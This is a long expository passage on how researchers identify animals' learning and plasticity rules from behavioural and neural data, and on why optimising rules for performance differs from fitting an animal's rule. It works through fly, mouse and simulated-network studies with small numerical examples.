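A reward from $n$ trials ago is now multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^n$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a reward from seven trials ago counts for about half as much as the latest one. The unknown $\lambda$ appears in high powers, so the strength is no longer a simple sum with one coefficient per term. Mehta and colleagues' method still works because it simulates the connections trial by trial.

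They fitted rules to the same 18 flies with and without a term for the connection's current strength. The rule without the term fitted as well as the earlier regression. Adding the term made the fit clearly better (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵), and the term's coefficient was negative, so the connections decayed. The result also held on data that the fit had not used. The size of the coefficient suggests that the flies forget somewhat more slowly than they learn, as other experiments on fly memory had found.

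This is good evidence that older rewards lose their influence. Rajagopalan and colleagues had also found that a simple model in which a reward's effect fades over about seven trials described the flies' behaviour well. The evidence about where the fading happens is weaker. It could happen in the synapses of the mushroom body, where Mehta and colleagues placed it, or in some later stage that turns the output neurons' activity into a choice.

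Forgetting also weakened the statistical case for reward expectation. In Rajagopalan and colleagues' simulations, the rule with plain reward failed because it could only move connections in one direction until they reached their limit. Subtracting the expected reward solves that problem, but so does decay. Mehta and colleagues therefore included decay in both rules when they compared plain reward with reward minus its expected value. Subtracting the expected reward still gave a better fit for most flies, but the difference was no longer significant by the usual standard (p = 0.067). Mehta and colleagues call the finding preliminary and suggest using larger datasets.

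The dopamine experiment is better evidence that flies compute an expectation than either of these fits is. A fly that forgot but didn't compute an expectation should have learned in the same way from sugar signals and from direct activation. The flies learned differently from the two, though a difference in strength or timing between the artificial and natural signals could also explain this.

### Measuring the connections

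Mehta and colleagues tested their method for neural activity only on simulated recordings. Newer experiments in mice can measure changes in connections during learning. In Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice used a brain-computer interface. A computer monitored one chosen neuron in the motor cortex, and the mouse earned rewards by changing that neuron's activity, so the experimenters knew exactly which neuron determined the reward. Mice learned the task within minutes, and the chosen neuron's activity increased more than that of neighbouring neurons.

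Daie and colleagues mapped how strongly neurons influenced one another before and after learning, by activating some neurons with light and imaging the responses of others. The map changed with learning, especially for neurons that were active before a trial began.

The 2025 conference abstract *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning* compares candidate rules with data from experiments of this kind. It starts from the exact gradient of task performance in a recurrent network and removes the parts that a synapse could not compute. This leaves a three-factor rule, which combines activity at the synapse with a reward signal. Among many rules of this type, this rule agreed best with the measured changes in both activity and connections. Models could reproduce the changes in connections only if they allowed plasticity within the motor cortex.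 In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oregon, Daie also describes the data as supporting a three-factor rule in which feedback about performance controls synaptic change.

Connection measurements constrain a plasticity rule much more tightly than choices do, because the rule has to explain which connections changed as well as how behaviour improved. But as in Ashwood and colleagues' comparison, researchers wrote all the candidate rules by hand, so the true rule may not be among them. Fitting a flexible rule to the same recordings could help test whether it is. The result is also compatible with the negative baselines in mice, because a synapse that follows the gradient only approximately, and only on average, could still make an animal repeat its last mistake.

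## When can data tell two learning rules apart?

A learning rule is identifiable from a set of data if no other candidate rule would have produced the same data. A good fit doesn't show that a rule is identifiable, because an untested rule might fit equally well. More data will help only if they include situations where the rules make different predictions.

### A learner with two explanations

Suppose an experimenter watches a learner on the bowl $f(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$ with $a = 1$, and sees its parameter go from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. Two rules fit perfectly:

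$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.2\,a\theta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.2\,\theta$$

The rule on the left is gradient descent with a step size of 0.2. The rule on the right ignores the loss and shrinks the parameter by a fifth at every step. When $a = 1$ they are the same formula, so no number of steps can tell them apart. On a bowl with $a = 3$, however, gradient descent moves the parameter from 1 to 0.4 and shrinking moves it from 1 to 0.8, so a single step distinguishes them.

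The choice of task also determines how much data the experimenter needs. With $a = 1.01$, the two predictions are 0.798 and 0.8. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.1, detecting that difference takes roughly 10,000 repetitions, while at $a = 3$ one measurement is usually enough.

Some rules still produce the same step when $a = 3$. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so with a step size of 0.2 it moves the learner from 1 to 0.8 on every bowl of this kind, just as shrinking does. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to move the bottom of the bowl. If the bottom is at 2, a learner that starts at 1 goes up to 1.2 under Newton's method and down to 0.8 under shrinking.

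Similarly, the mice that learned to report the side of a pattern always received a reward of 0 or 1, so $r$ and $r^2$ were equal on every trial, and no fit to their choices could show which of the two their rule contained. Mehta and colleagues give the same example for a neuron's input $x$, and call such underdetermined fits "sloppy". They expect unlimited data to make their fitted rules unique, but this can be true only if the data also cover enough different inputs.

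### Naming the rule that trained a network

Artificial networks make a good test case because the researcher knows which rule trained them. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, ran 1,056 training experiments with four rules. Two of them, momentum and Adam, use backpropagation, which relies on the strengths of the forward connections to send errors backwards. Real neurons probably have no access to those strengths, so the other two rules do without them. Feedback alignment sends errors back through random connections, and information alignment adjusts the backward connections with a partly Hebbian rule.

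Nayebi and colleagues then tried to identify the learning rule from measurements a neuroscientist might make. At up to 21 points during training, they computed statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights, of its units' activity, and of how strongly its output responded to small changes in its input. They trained classifiers on three quarters of the examples and tested them on the rest, where guessing would score 25%.

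The best classifier rarely misidentified the learning rule. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse momentum with Adam, two rules that differ mainly in how far they move each weight. The networks' performance was much less useful for identifying the rule. Networks trained with momentum and information alignment reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but their internal measurements were easy to tell apart.

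The best classifier did almost as well on network architectures it had not been trained on. It did less well on new tasks, especially when it was trained on networks that learned from labelled images and tested on networks that learned from unlabelled ones.

A few measurements spread widely over training identified the rule better than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds. Experimenters who record only from trained animals may therefore miss most of the evidence. Nayebi and colleagues cite earlier work in which time-averaged recordings from adult macaques could not distinguish many classes of learning rule.

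To imitate real recordings, Nayebi and colleagues added noise and left out most of the units. They tested only one network design and the two rules that avoid backpropagation's backward copies of the weights. Activity was the most reliable measurement under these conditions. Weights had been the most robust measurement when the classifier had few time points, but a little measurement noise could make them nearly useless. They suggest recording the activity of several hundred neurons at wide intervals during learning.

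Their success depends on the short list of rules. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of all four, and it has to pick one even if an animal uses a fifth. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) also points out that nobody has labelled examples for animals, because the animal's learning rule is what the experiment is supposed to find.

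### Matching activity but not synapses

Learning rules are harder to tell apart when the candidates come from a flexible family. In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2023) simulated a neuron that learned by Oja's rule, then searched for other rules that would produce similar activity. They used a small neural network as the candidate rule and trained a second network to distinguish the activity it produced from the original. They adjusted the candidate until the second network could no longer tell the two apart.

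The search found rules that reproduced the statistics of the activity but changed the synapses quite differently. The synapses of such a neuron come to represent the direction in which its inputs vary most under Oja's rule, but not under the substitute rules, so the neuron no longer did the same computation. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the candidate rule more information, such as the activity of all the neurons, they found further rules that fitted.

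In the reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper, one reviewer argued that the rules can be told apart in principle, because Oja's rule is a polynomial in the activity and the synaptic strength, and two different polynomials can't agree everywhere. On this view, the ambiguity came from limited data, an overly flexible rule and the fitting method. Two reviewers also noted that the search seemed to match only the neuron's output, without checking how that output related to the neuron's inputs.

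Hidden inputs alone can make a correct rule look wrong. Suppose a neuron's activity is $y = wx$, where $x$ is its input and $w$ is the connection strength, and an experimenter sees the activity rise from 0.5 to 0.875 after one step of Oja's rule, $\Delta w = xy - y^2w$. If the input is 1 and the strength starts at 0.5, the rule predicts exactly this rise, because the strength grows by $0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375$. But an experimenter who believes that the input is 0.5 and the strength is 1 will calculate a change of $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ and wrongly reject Oja's rule. Mehta and colleagues gave their model the true inputs and matched each run step by step, which helps to explain why they could recover the same rule.

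I think the reviewers are right about the principle, but it offers little comfort to an experimenter who cannot record the inputs.

Even when the inputs are known, a model can match activity well while getting the connection strengths wrong. This happened in some of Mehta and colleagues' simulations because of saturation. A rule based on plain reward only ever strengthened the connections, so the receiving neuron ended up almost fully active. With an input of 1, a strength of 5 gives an activity of 0.993 and a strength of 8 gives 0.9997, so a fit that confuses the two makes almost no error in activity. A weaker input would reveal the mistake, because at an input of 0.1 the activities are 0.62 and 0.69.

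Choices are one step further from the synapses. The table shows how well a fitted neural network recovered five simulated rules. In these rules, $r$ is the reward minus its expected value. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect match.

| True rule for $\Delta w$ | Deviance explained in choices | $R^2$ for activity | $R^2$ for connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| $xr$ | 65% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| $xr^2 - 0.05y$ | 35% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
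| $xr - 0.05w$ | 57% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| $xr^2 - 0.05xwr$ | 53% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| $xywr - 0.05r$ | 80% | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The fit recovered connections worst for the rule whose choices it explained best, and best for the rule whose choices it explained worst. This may be partly because some rules make choices more predictable than others. Each figure is also an average of only three runs.

### Wrong assumptions about the learner

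Every fit also assumes a circuit, and an error in that circuit can distort the inferred rule. Suppose a neuron receives input from two cells that are always active together, but the model includes only one of them. If the synapse from the missing cell grows stronger, the fit will attribute the neuron's growing response to the other synapse. Mehta and colleagues' test with half the neurons unrecorded was easier, because the missing neurons were outputs that did not influence the recorded ones. They expect wiring diagrams of real brains to help, but warn that these diagrams can omit information relevant to plasticity and so make the fit wrong.

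Unknown starting weights make learning rules harder to tell apart even if the modelled circuit is right, because many settings of the synapses can implement the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks with several linear layers and concludes that isolated changes in synapses may therefore not be enough to infer how a network learns.

A chain of two connections with strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, so strengths of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as strengths of 2 and 0.5. Suppose both chains learn by gradient descent towards a product of 2, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 2)^2$ and a step size of 0.1. After one step, the product is 1.21 in the chain that started at 1 and 1, and 1.435 in the other. An experimenter who sees 1.435 but assumes that both strengths started at 1 will infer a step size of about 0.2, twice the true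 value.

For models of behaviour, Liu and colleagues estimated the starting policy weights of simulated animals from how their first 100 choices depended on the stimulus. For the real mice they set these weights to zero, since the animals began close to chance. They also proved that changes in a policy weight can be identified from choices in a very simple case. There is one weight, the input is 1 or $-1$ with equal chance, and many animals start with exactly the same weight. With $N$ animals that turn right with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated weight is about

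$$\text{SE}(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The standard error shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so with enough animals researchers could measure the change from one trial to the next. But with 100 animals and $p = 0.5$ the standard error is still 0.2, ten times the mouse's update of 0.02 in the earlier example. Measuring one such update directly would take tens of thousands of identical animals. Researchers therefore have to assume that the same rule applies across many trials, and usually across animals. By the same formula, measurement is harder when behaviour is close to saturation. At $p = 0.99$, the same precision takes about 25 times as many animals as at $p = 0.5$.

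The family of candidate rules can be too narrow as well as too broad. Suppose the learner on the bowls shrinks its parameter by a fifth at each step, but the experimenter fits only gradient descent, using one step from 1 on each of the bowls with $a = 1$ and $a = 3$. Least squares gives a step size of 0.08, which predicts 0.92 and 0.76, when the learner went to 0.8 both times. The fit returns a precise step size even though the learner doesn't have one. Here the errors reveal the problem because they have opposite signs on the two bowls. With data from only one bowl, the fit would have had no error.

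A neural network can represent both rules, but where the data don't distinguish between them, what it learns depends on its own biases. Liu and colleagues note that such networks tend to learn smooth functions, and that it is unclear whether this bias suits other learners.

### Changing the map from brain to behaviour

An experimenter can distinguish between candidate learning rules for an animal by choosing a task on which they make different predictions, just as the second bowl distinguished between rules for the simple learner. Portes and colleagues propose to do this with a brain-machine interface like the one Daie and colleagues used in mice, except that the recorded activity moves a cursor. The decoder, a matrix $D$, sets how much each neuron moves the cursor in each direction. Nobody knows this map exactly for ordinary movement, but with an interface the experimenter does, and can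 change it overnight or in the middle of a session.

Their method separates two kinds of rule. A supervised rule uses the cursor's error $e$, including its direction, and needs an internal model $M$ of which neurons were responsible. After the experimenter changes the decoder, the brain can't immediately know the new one, so $M$ will be somewhat wrong. A reinforcement rule needs no such model. It relies on random fluctuations in activity, and reinforces those that happened to bring more reward. In a simple feedforward network, the average change in activity $h$ is

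$$\text{supervised: } \Delta h \propto M e, \qquad \text{reinforcement: } \Delta h \propto C D^{\top} e$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the fluctuations, which describes how large they are and which neurons fluctuate together. If the fluctuations are independent and equally large, $C$ has no effect on the direction, and the reinforcement rule on average follows the true gradient.

Suppose two neurons move a cursor equally, and the experimenter then disconnects the second one, so the cursor stops short of its target. A supervised rule that still assumes both neurons move the cursor equally will increase the activity of both by the same amount. Under a reinforcement rule, only the first neuron's fluctuations affect the reward, so on average only that neuron's activity will increase. Both rules bring the cursor closer to the target, but they differ in how they change the disconnected neuron's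 activity.

In a recurrent network, activity at one moment affects activity at the next, so Portes and colleagues compare changes in the way activity flows. They fit $h_{t+1} \approx A h_t$ to recordings from before and after learning. From any state $h$, the observed change in flow is then

$$\Delta F(h) = (A_{\text{late}} - A_{\text{early}})\,h$$

Each rule predicts a direction for this change from the cursor errors, the recorded activity, and either the decoder or $M$. The method averages the cosine of the angle between the predicted and observed changes, and favours the rule with the higher average. It doesn't require knowing the network's internal connections or its learning rate.

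### When the method works

Portes and colleagues tested this on simulated networks, usually with 50 units, that moved a cursor to one of four targets. They trained each network with one decoder, then switched decoders and had one copy of the network relearn the task by supervised learning and a second copy by reinforcement learning. The method identified the correct rule as long as $M$ and the new decoder were different enough. It also worked when the decoder read only 25 of 200 units, and when the network controlled the cursor's velocity instead of its position.

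In a real experiment, $M$ is unknown. Portes and colleagues estimated it from the relation between activity and cursor movements before the switch, and the estimate was good enough to identify supervised learning unless the old and new decoders were very similar.

Other conditions made the method fail:

- If the network gradually corrected $M$ during training, the rules could be told apart early on but not later, when $M$ had come close to the decoder.
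- If strong feedback about the cursor entered the network through connections matching $M$, a network trained by reinforcement looked as though it had used supervised learning.
- If the random fluctuations were confined to very few patterns of activity, the method could not reliably identify supervised learning.

If the two neurons in the example always fluctuate together, the disconnected one is just as strongly associated with reward as the connected one. A reinforcement rule will then increase the activity of both, as the supervised rule does.

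The method also assumes that learning changes only the connections within the recorded network, and that little learning happens in the blocks used to measure activity before and after. The model leaves out attention, which could also change activity. Using the method on real data would require recording many neurons over long periods.

If activity changed in the direction that $M$ predicts, this would be evidence of a biased rule with that particular bias. That is a narrower conclusion than the labels suggest, since some rule outside the two tested might share the bias. Portes and colleagues regard their two rules as representatives of broader classes, and the method still worked, though with lower scores, when they replaced the supervised rule with a biased form of backpropagation. The brain may also use both kinds of learning at once, for example in the cerebellum and the basal ganglia,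 and the motor cortex could then show a mixture that neither prediction fits well.

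## Why does training for performance not recover an animal's rule?

Training for performance recovers an animal's learning rule only if that rule happens to be the best one for the tasks and measure of success that the researcher chose. Animals learn well, so they may use the best rule, and an outer loop could then find it without any recordings. Researchers could also use performance to choose between rules when several fit the data equally well, as often happens.

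### One rule, two objectives

As the fits to mice and flies showed, both kinds of training can use the same update rule and the same backpropagation through a run. Only the quantity that the outer loop minimises is different:

$$\text{performance: } \min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_f\big[f(\theta_T(f,\phi))\big] \qquad\qquad \text{fitting: } \min_\phi\; \sum_t \ell\big(m_t(\phi),\, o_t\big)$$

On the left is the expected task loss, and on the right is the mismatch $\ell$ between the simulated learner's behaviour $m_t$ and the observations $o_t$. The fitting objective doesn't depend on whether the animal was learning well or badly.

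Take the two bowls again, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is 1 or 3 with equal chance and every run starts at 1. The expected loss after one step is $1 - 5\phi + 7\phi^2$. As the earlier example found, this is lowest at a step size of 0.357, where it equals 0.107. Now suppose that a real learner uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.2. It moves from 1 to 0.8 on the shallow bowl and from 1 to 0.4 on the steep one. Its expected loss is 0.28, more than two and a half times the minimum. A researcher who fits a step size to those two movements minimises the average squared mismatch,

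$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\phi-0.8)^2 + (1-3\phi-0.4)^2\big] = 5\,(\phi - 0.2)^2$$

which is zero at 0.2.

If both outer loops start at a step size of 0.25, they move in opposite directions. The slope of the expected loss there is $-1.5$, so training for performance increases the step size, while the slope of the mismatch is $+0.5$, so fitting decreases it. Sampling more bowls would make the estimate of 0.357 more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 0.2.

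Looking for a rule that performs exactly as well as the learner wouldn't help much. A step size of 0.514 also gives an expected loss of 0.28, but it overshoots the bottom of the steep bowl and lands at $-0.54$.

| | Training for performance | Fitting an animal's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tasks, often as many as a computer can generate | A limited record of what particular animals did |
| Outer objective | Low loss or high reward | Close match to the record |
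| Test of success | Performance on new tasks | Predictions for new animals, new trials or an intervention |
| A learner that repeats its mistakes | A fault to remove | A fact to reproduce |

Real mice do seem to repeat their mistakes, since the best fits to their choices had a negative baseline. In the earlier example, a baseline of $-0.2$ made the changes in a mouse's stimulus weight erratic but left their average at 0.012. With a baseline of 0.4, the weight would rise by 0.012 whichever way the mouse turned. Steady increases give slightly higher accuracy on average than erratic changes with the same mean, because each further increase in the weight adds less to the chance of a correct choice. On trials like this one, an outer loop that trained for accuracy would therefore raise the baseline towards 0.4, even though a negative baseline fits the mice's choices better.

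Liu and colleagues cite the 2016 learned optimiser as related work, but describe inferring an animal's rule as "a fundamentally different goal" from training agents to learn well across tasks. One reason they give is that animals often behave in biased or suboptimal ways, so researchers can't narrow down the candidate rules by assuming that animals maximise reward.

### Was evolution an outer loop?

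The best argument that training for performance should recover an animal's learning rule is that evolution also acts as an outer loop. Animals learn within their lifetimes, and over many generations natural selection favours those whose learning helped them leave descendants. If selection has had long enough to work, the surviving rules should be good, and a rule that a computer optimises for similar tasks should resemble them.

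There is some evidence that optimisation helped shape how people learn. People generally learn more from outcomes that are better than expected than from outcomes that are worse. In their reply to commentaries on *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz and colleagues report the same asymmetry in meta-learned models, although nobody builds it in. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks also learned faster when payoffs kept changing, as people do. Such matches would be surprising if optimisation had played no part in how people came to learn this way.

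But the argument implies only that the rule was good for something. A step size of 0.2 is far from the best for bowls with curvatures of 1 and 3, but it is the best for a bowl with a curvature of 5. It is also the best for the original two bowls if a penalty on larger steps, such as one for energy use, adds $2.2\,\phi$ to the loss. Someone who already knows that the learner uses 0.2 can always find tasks or penalties that make it optimal. Predicting 0.2 in advance would require knowing the learner's actual tasks and penalties, which for an animal are those its ancestors faced.

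Nobody knows that task distribution in any detail, and it certainly did not include turning a wheel to report the side of a striped pattern. A rule that worked well for mice in the wild may therefore perform poorly in the laboratory. When the screen shows the right answer on every trial, a mouse that repeats an unrewarded choice misses out on water, but the same habit might do little harm where a food source often fails once and then recovers. That could explain the negative baseline, though nobody has shown that it does.

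How much an animal should learn depends on similar unknowns. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* describes experiments by Lange and Sprekeler in which meta-learned agents ranged from exploratory learners to agents with hard-coded behaviour, depending on how varied and complex the tasks were and how long the agent lived. Agents with short lives did best by taking small rewards that were easy to find, while those with longer lives did better by exploring.

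Biology also limits which learning rules an animal can use. A synapse can use only the signals that reach it, and growing and running a brain takes energy. An outer loop that ignores these limits can find a rule that no animal could implement. If it includes the wrong limits, it will optimise over the wrong set of rules, which may exclude the one the animal uses.

An outer loop also doesn't always find the best rule in its set. Duan and colleagues' network could represent a better algorithm for the 50-armed bandit problem than the one reinforcement learning found. Natural selection can also miss the best rule, especially if a slightly better rule would hardly change how many offspring an animal has. Hattori's mice, for instance, never learned the alternation that earned more reward in their task, although networks trained on the same task did.

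Binz and colleagues themselves write that the evolutionary perspective is not the most useful one for modelling human cognition, because nobody wants to simulate all of evolution. They propose measuring people's expectations directly instead.

### When the task or the body changes the rule

The plasticity rule that simulated evolution produces depends heavily on the details of the environment and the network. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved plasticity rules for agents that had to learn which foods were good. Each food was a mixture of nutritious and poisonous ingredients, and the ingredients' values changed from time to time.

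In the simplest version, the agent did not move. It received the amounts of the ingredients, $x$, and predicted the food's value as $y = w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds one connection strength per ingredient. Then it learned the true value $R$, with some noise, and updated its connections. The rule was a sum of eight terms:

$$\Delta w = \eta\big[R\,(\phi_1 xy + \phi_2 y + \phi_3 x + \phi_4) + \phi_5 xy + \phi_6 y + \phi_7 x + \phi_8\big]$$

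A genetic algorithm chose the learning rate $\eta$ and the eight coefficients. In each generation it kept the best tenth of the agents and replaced the rest with slightly altered copies of that tenth.

When the agents' fitness depended on accurate predictions, the coefficients converged to nearly the same values in all 100 combinations of noise and environmental change that Giannakakis and colleagues tried. Only $\phi_3$ and $\phi_5$ remained, with opposite signs, which gives

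$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\,(R - y)$$

This is gradient descent on the squared prediction error, so evolution had produced a textbook rule. But the learning rate depended on the environment. It was higher when the two sets of ingredient values were further apart and lower when the feedback was noisier. When the sets were similar and the feedback was very noisy, the rate fell to about zero, because an agent that stayed at the average of the two sets did better than one that learned from misleading feedback. The rate also fell towards zero when the values changed too often for learning to keep up.

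Giannakakis and colleagues then changed the task slightly. The agent now had to decide whether to eat each food, with $y = 1$ for yes and $y = 0$ for no, and its fitness was the total value of what it ate. Evolution found a different rule:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\,(\alpha_y R + \beta_y)$$

Here $\alpha_y$ and $\beta_y$ depend only on the decision. Suppose a food contains one unit of a single ingredient worth 0.5, and ignore the normalisation step that follows each update. An agent that values the ingredient at 0.3 should raise its estimate, and one that values it at 0.9 should lower it. The prediction rule does this, but the decision rule changes both estimates by the same amount because both agents choose to eat.

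Selection rewarded these agents for good decisions, and anyone who optimised for accurate prediction instead would have guessed the wrong learning rule. The comparison doesn't show whether the measure of fitness alone caused the difference, because the agents' output also changed, from a number to a yes or no.

In the last experiments, the agents moved around a two-dimensional world looking for food. The plastic network still estimated the value of the nearest food, but a separate motor network, whose connections were fixed during life, converted that estimate into movement. The two networks evolved together. The best agents found good food and avoided poison, yet their plasticity rules had no discernible pattern. Some learned to rate poison as good and food as bad, and did just as well as the others because their motor networks had evolved to steer them towards whatever the plastic network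 rated as bad.

When Giannakakis and colleagues limited the signal between the two networks to yes or no, performance stayed the same but the evolved rules became more alike. How tightly performance constrains a plasticity rule therefore depends on the circuit around it. A real brain has a lot of circuitry between each synapse and the animal's behaviour, so natural selection may constrain its plasticity rules much less than the simple agent suggests.

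### Rules that give a network a stated function

Some neuroscientists optimise plasticity rules in the hope of learning about real synapses. Basile Confavreux and colleagues began this line of work in 2020 by searching for rules that build a chosen function into a network. Tim Vogels, one of the group, explains in the abstract of a talk, *Meta-learning functional plasticity rules in neural networks*, that experimenters can't easily observe changes at individual synapses. The group therefore infers rules from recorded activity, prior knowledge of what the network computes, or both. With a hand-designed loss, the method recovered known rules in simple networks.

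An outer loop can recover a known rule in this way if the researcher already knows what the rule achieves, but other rules may achieve the same thing. Oja's rule, $\Delta w = xy - y^2 w$, brings a connection to a strength of 1 if the input $x$ is always 1 and the activity is $y = wx$. So does the rule $\Delta w = xy - yw$, as long as the steps are small. A loss that measures only the final strength therefore gives both rules a perfect score. Detecting the difference between them requires a record of the learning itself, where at a strength of 0.5, for example, $\Delta w$ is 0.375 under Oja's rule and 0.25 under the other.

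The group found the same ambiguity in much larger models. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues, 2025) describes using evolution strategies to find rules that let networks of spiking neurons solve simple memory tasks. Several different rules worked equally well, but the alternatives were cumbersome to explore because evolution strategies return only one solution at a time.

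A different search method can return many solutions at once. Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) had already used one such method, simulation-based inference, in *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference*. This method runs many simulations and estimates which ranges of the meta-parameters produce a network with the required properties, and so yields a family of rules.

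Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Memory by a thousand rules*, applied this approach on a large scale. Their networks contained excitatory neurons, which make other cells more active, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less active. That gives four kinds of connection, each with its own rule. They searched for sets of four rules, using stability of the network's activity as the only criterion, and found thousands. Almost all of these networks also showed simple forms of memory, such as responding differently to new and familiar stimuli. Most of the rules were stable only in combination with others.

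This result should make researchers cautious about inferring a rule's purpose from what a network can do. If a stable network needs little else to remember familiar stimuli, finding such memory in a brain is poor evidence that natural selection shaped the plasticity rules for memory. Fitting a rule to one kind of synapse while holding the others fixed may also give the wrong rule, because the fitted rule has to make up for the changes that the model leaves out.

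Every working brain has to keep its activity stable, so a researcher can safely use stability as the objective, but thousands of sets of rules achieve it. A more demanding objective, such as solving a particular memory task as well as possible, leaves fewer rules but is much more likely to be something the brain does not optimise. Even a demanding objective may leave many rules. *Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* evolved rules in a detailed model of the mouse's visual cortex and again found families of rules that produced similar memory behaviour.

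### Meta-learned models of cognition

Psychologists have a more developed case for using optimised learners. In a rational analysis, they specify a person's goal and environment, work out how an ideal learner would behave, and compare that with how people behave. If the two don't match, they revise their assumptions and try again. They usually derive the ideal learner from Bayes' rule, but Marcel Binz and colleagues argue in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* that meta-learning can be used instead.

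Ortega and colleagues' running example is a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next. If the average lengths of species have a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2, the best prediction by Bayes' rule is about 13.8 centimetres. This is a little below the average of the three measurements because most species are smaller. Ortega and colleagues argue that a recurrent network trained on enough simulated species will learn to make nearly the same prediction.

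Binz and colleagues give four reasons to use the network:

- It can approximate the ideal when the exact calculation would take too long.
- It needs only examples of the environment, not a formula for how the environment works.
- Researchers can limit its size, to model people with limited memory or time.
- They can build findings about the brain into its architecture.

Limiting the network has produced some interesting matches with human behaviour. When Dasgupta and colleagues restricted a network to a single hidden unit, it made several well-known human errors, including neglecting how common something is to begin with. Binz and colleagues limited the amount of information needed to describe a network's weights and trained it to choose between options with several features. Like people in the same situations, the network relied on the most informative feature alone when it knew which one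 that was, and weighted all the features equally when it knew only whether each counted for or against an option.

Training for performance can fail to give agents a human way of learning. Kumar and colleagues gave people and meta-trained agents two versions of the same task, one with patterns that followed simple abstract rules and one without such structure. People found the structured version easier, while the agents found the unstructured one easier, even when they had trained only on the structured version. The agents became more like people when Kumar and colleagues also trained them to reproduce people's written descriptions of the tasks.

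*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* with commentaries and a reply. Vriens, Horan and colleagues object that the models are black boxes with up to billions of free parameters, which makes them hard to interpret or disprove. They would rather start from a model of known brain circuits and let meta-learning adjust a few of its settings. Binz and colleagues answer that the parameters are not free to fit human data, because training sets them only for performance on the task. Each model therefore makes definite predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

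That answer is right about the parameters, and it makes a match with human behaviour more impressive than one from a fitted model. But it also means that nothing in the training pulls the model towards the rule people use. If a model fails, researchers can still change the training tasks, the architecture or the limits on its size, and each change produces a new ideal learner.

Critics of Bayesian models complain that researchers choose the prior arbitrarily. A meta-learned model needs a collection of training tasks, and Calderan and Visalli see no reason why that choice should be easier to justify. Binz and colleagues reply that examples are easier to obtain than formulas. Researchers can collect them from people, using methods that draw out what people expect, or ask a language model to generate realistic problems. This is a good answer, but when the examples come from people, the model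 is human-like partly because of data about humans, not purely because of optimisation.

Erin Grant argues in another commentary that meta-learned models are so flexible that behaviour alone constrains them too weakly. She wants researchers to test them against evidence from neuroscience and mathematical theory too. She favours methods like MAML because their gradient steps have a precise Bayesian interpretation. Binz and colleagues agree that gradient-based models are worth comparing with recurrent ones, and suggest testing which better explains how people behave.

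Much of this dispute is less relevant to animals' learning rules than it first appears, because Binz and colleagues defend meta-learning only as a tool for building ideal learners and do not claim to explain how people acquire their ways of learning. Like the prefrontal networks, an ideal learner can help to explain why a pattern of behaviour makes sense, but not which steps produce it.

### What an optimised rule is good for

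An optimised rule can still help neuroscientists if they test it against data, for example by suggesting hypotheses. The prefrontal theory, which began with networks trained for reward, led to the prediction that blocking plasticity should impair novices but not experts. Nobody would have made that prediction by fitting curves to choices. Hattori and colleagues' experiment could have refuted it however well the networks performed.

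A rule trained for performance can also serve as a benchmark. Fitting shows that the learner on the two bowls uses a step size of 0.2. Comparing its loss of 0.28 with the best possible 0.107 shows that this is slow, which the fit alone can't show, and raises the question of what holds the learner back. A researcher could then test explanations. If larger steps carry a penalty, the learner should take larger ones when the penalty falls. If it expects steeper bowls, long experience of shallow ones might change its step size. The fit is still necessary, because a researcher who assumed the learner was optimal would have reported the wrong step size.

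An optimised rule can also serve as a prior, a starting belief that is updated with data. Suppose a researcher expects a step size of 0.357, give or take 0.1, and a small experiment gives an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. The two are equally precise, so the combined estimate is halfway between them, at 0.279. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the combined estimate is 0.202, so the wrong starting belief hardly matters. But if the researcher had expected 0.357, give or take only 0.01, the small experiment would have moved the estimate by less than 0.002. If a paper then reported the result as the animal's step size, the number would mostly reflect the researcher's assumption.

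A broad family of rules is a safer prior than a single optimum because it is more likely to contain the animal's rule. The rules that keep a network stable are a natural choice, and experimenters could discard those that don't fit their recordings. *Memories by a thousand rules* (2024), an earlier conference abstract from Confavreux's group, describes applying the search to data from living animals. The search still found thousands of rules that could support learning and memory.
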